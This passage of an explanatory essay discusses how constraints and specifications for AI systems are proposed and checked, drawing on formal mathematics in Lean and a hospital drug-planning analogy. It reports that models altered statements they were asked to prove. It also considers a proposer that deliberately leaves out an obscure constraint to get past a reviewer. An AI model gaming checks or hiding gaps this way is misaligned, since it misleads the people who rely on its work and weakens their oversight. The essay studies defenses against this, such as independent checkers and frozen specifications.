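This precaution has a practical basis, because in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, models that had to help prove an assertion sometimes altered it instead, whether or not they meant to. But Comparator protects only a statement that people already trust. If the prover had written the statement and left out a condition, Comparator would accept the proof, because the two copies would match. None of the studies of reviewers described so far tested people against a proposer that had an incentive to hide a gap, so reviewers may make more errors in that situation than those studies found.

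### What might help

Researchers and designers have several options for changing who proposes constraints and when. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Have a separate system propose constraints or look for faults | Tested on accidental errors, but only argued for against deliberate ones |
| Have people write constraints before they see the model's | Used in mathematics, but the benefit of this order is only argued for |
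| Derive new constraints from accepted ones | Used in mathematics to find faulty definitions, without a controlled test |
| Freeze the specification before anyone generates answers | Used and technically enforced in mathematics, but only argued for elsewhere |

The audit of CLEVER by Sosso and colleagues is the strongest evidence for using separate systems, since agents that wrote their own specifications exposed errors in half of the published ones. AlphaProof's discoveries also support this remedy. If the first system might omit something deliberately, the second should have no reason to protect it. A developer could reward the second system for each real gap it finds, and not for answers that pass. It would still need to know the missing fact, and dissimilar models sometimes overlook the same things.

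If the doctor writes down her own constraints before she sees the system's, its list can't limit what she thinks of. She can then compare the two, and if the system left out something obvious, she has a reason to distrust the rest of its list. But she can't write a constraint about an interaction she has never heard of, and a proposer that can predict this comparison could include everything obvious and leave out something obscure. The existing experiments also can't show how much the order matters. Staats and colleagues had students write five invariants before judging Daikon's, but every student did this, so there was no comparison group.

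A reviewer who can't judge a definition may be able to judge what follows from it. Someone who doesn't know how Lean represents polynomials can still say that x + 1 has only odd coefficients. If the definition implies otherwise, the definition is wrong. The Formal Conjectures collection includes 2,144 small test statements, 98% of which have proofs, and many of them check definitions in this way.

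However, deriving new constraints from accepted ones can't fill a gap in the accepted set. Suppose a reviewer accepts sin(x) = sin(π − x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x). Together they imply that sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). This is a useful extra test because it might expose a fault that the first two tests missed on the inputs tried. But any program that breaks the derived relation must also break one of the original two on some input. In general, if accepted constraints imply a new one, every answer that violates the new constraint already violates an accepted one. So the doctor can't find the missing drug interaction by deriving consequences from her list.

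Fixing a specification early prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit an answer, even by accident. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of asking Lean for the value of 1/2 × 2. The answer is 1 with fractions but 0 with whole numbers, because Lean then rounds 1/2 down to 0. If the question doesn't specify the kind of number, Lean infers it only after an answer is given, and both answers count as correct. The collection now requires the type of the answer to be fixed in advance.

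*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) also fixes its definition of a "powerful" number, by copying the collection's and recording the exact version, so that nobody has to trust a translation. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 36 = 2² × 3². Copying the definition prevents new errors but keeps the original's oddities, such as counting 0 and 1 as powerful. This could matter because the conjecture says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The paper has to point out that it is harmless because 2 isn't powerful.

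Adamczewski and Bloom took this approach with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Contributors to the collection had already formalized 50 of them. An automatic system formalized the other 18, and Bloom reviewed its formalizations. The models could prove or disprove each conjecture but couldn't change its statement. GPT-6 Astra resolved two within the budget, and the other four models resolved none. It disproved one that Erdős and his co-authors had suspected was true. Because people had fixed the statement beforehand, the model couldn't have gotten that result by reinterpreting the question.

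Freezing a statement is a problem when it turns out to be wrong. The AI prover in *h1* (2026) proved eight statements from the collection, two of them only after someone had corrected the wording. Refusing such corrections would preserve known mistakes, but each correction needs fresh vetting, since a change that makes a statement provable may also make it easier to prove than intended. Old releases of the collection therefore stay as they are, and corrections go into the next one, so that people can see what changed.

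Hospitals would have to revisit their specifications more often than mathematicians do, because new drugs arrive and doctors learn about new side effects. The AI system may well be the first to suggest how the constraints should change. If it suggests a change after one of its own plans has failed a check, the doctor has to decide whether the constraint or the plan was wrong.
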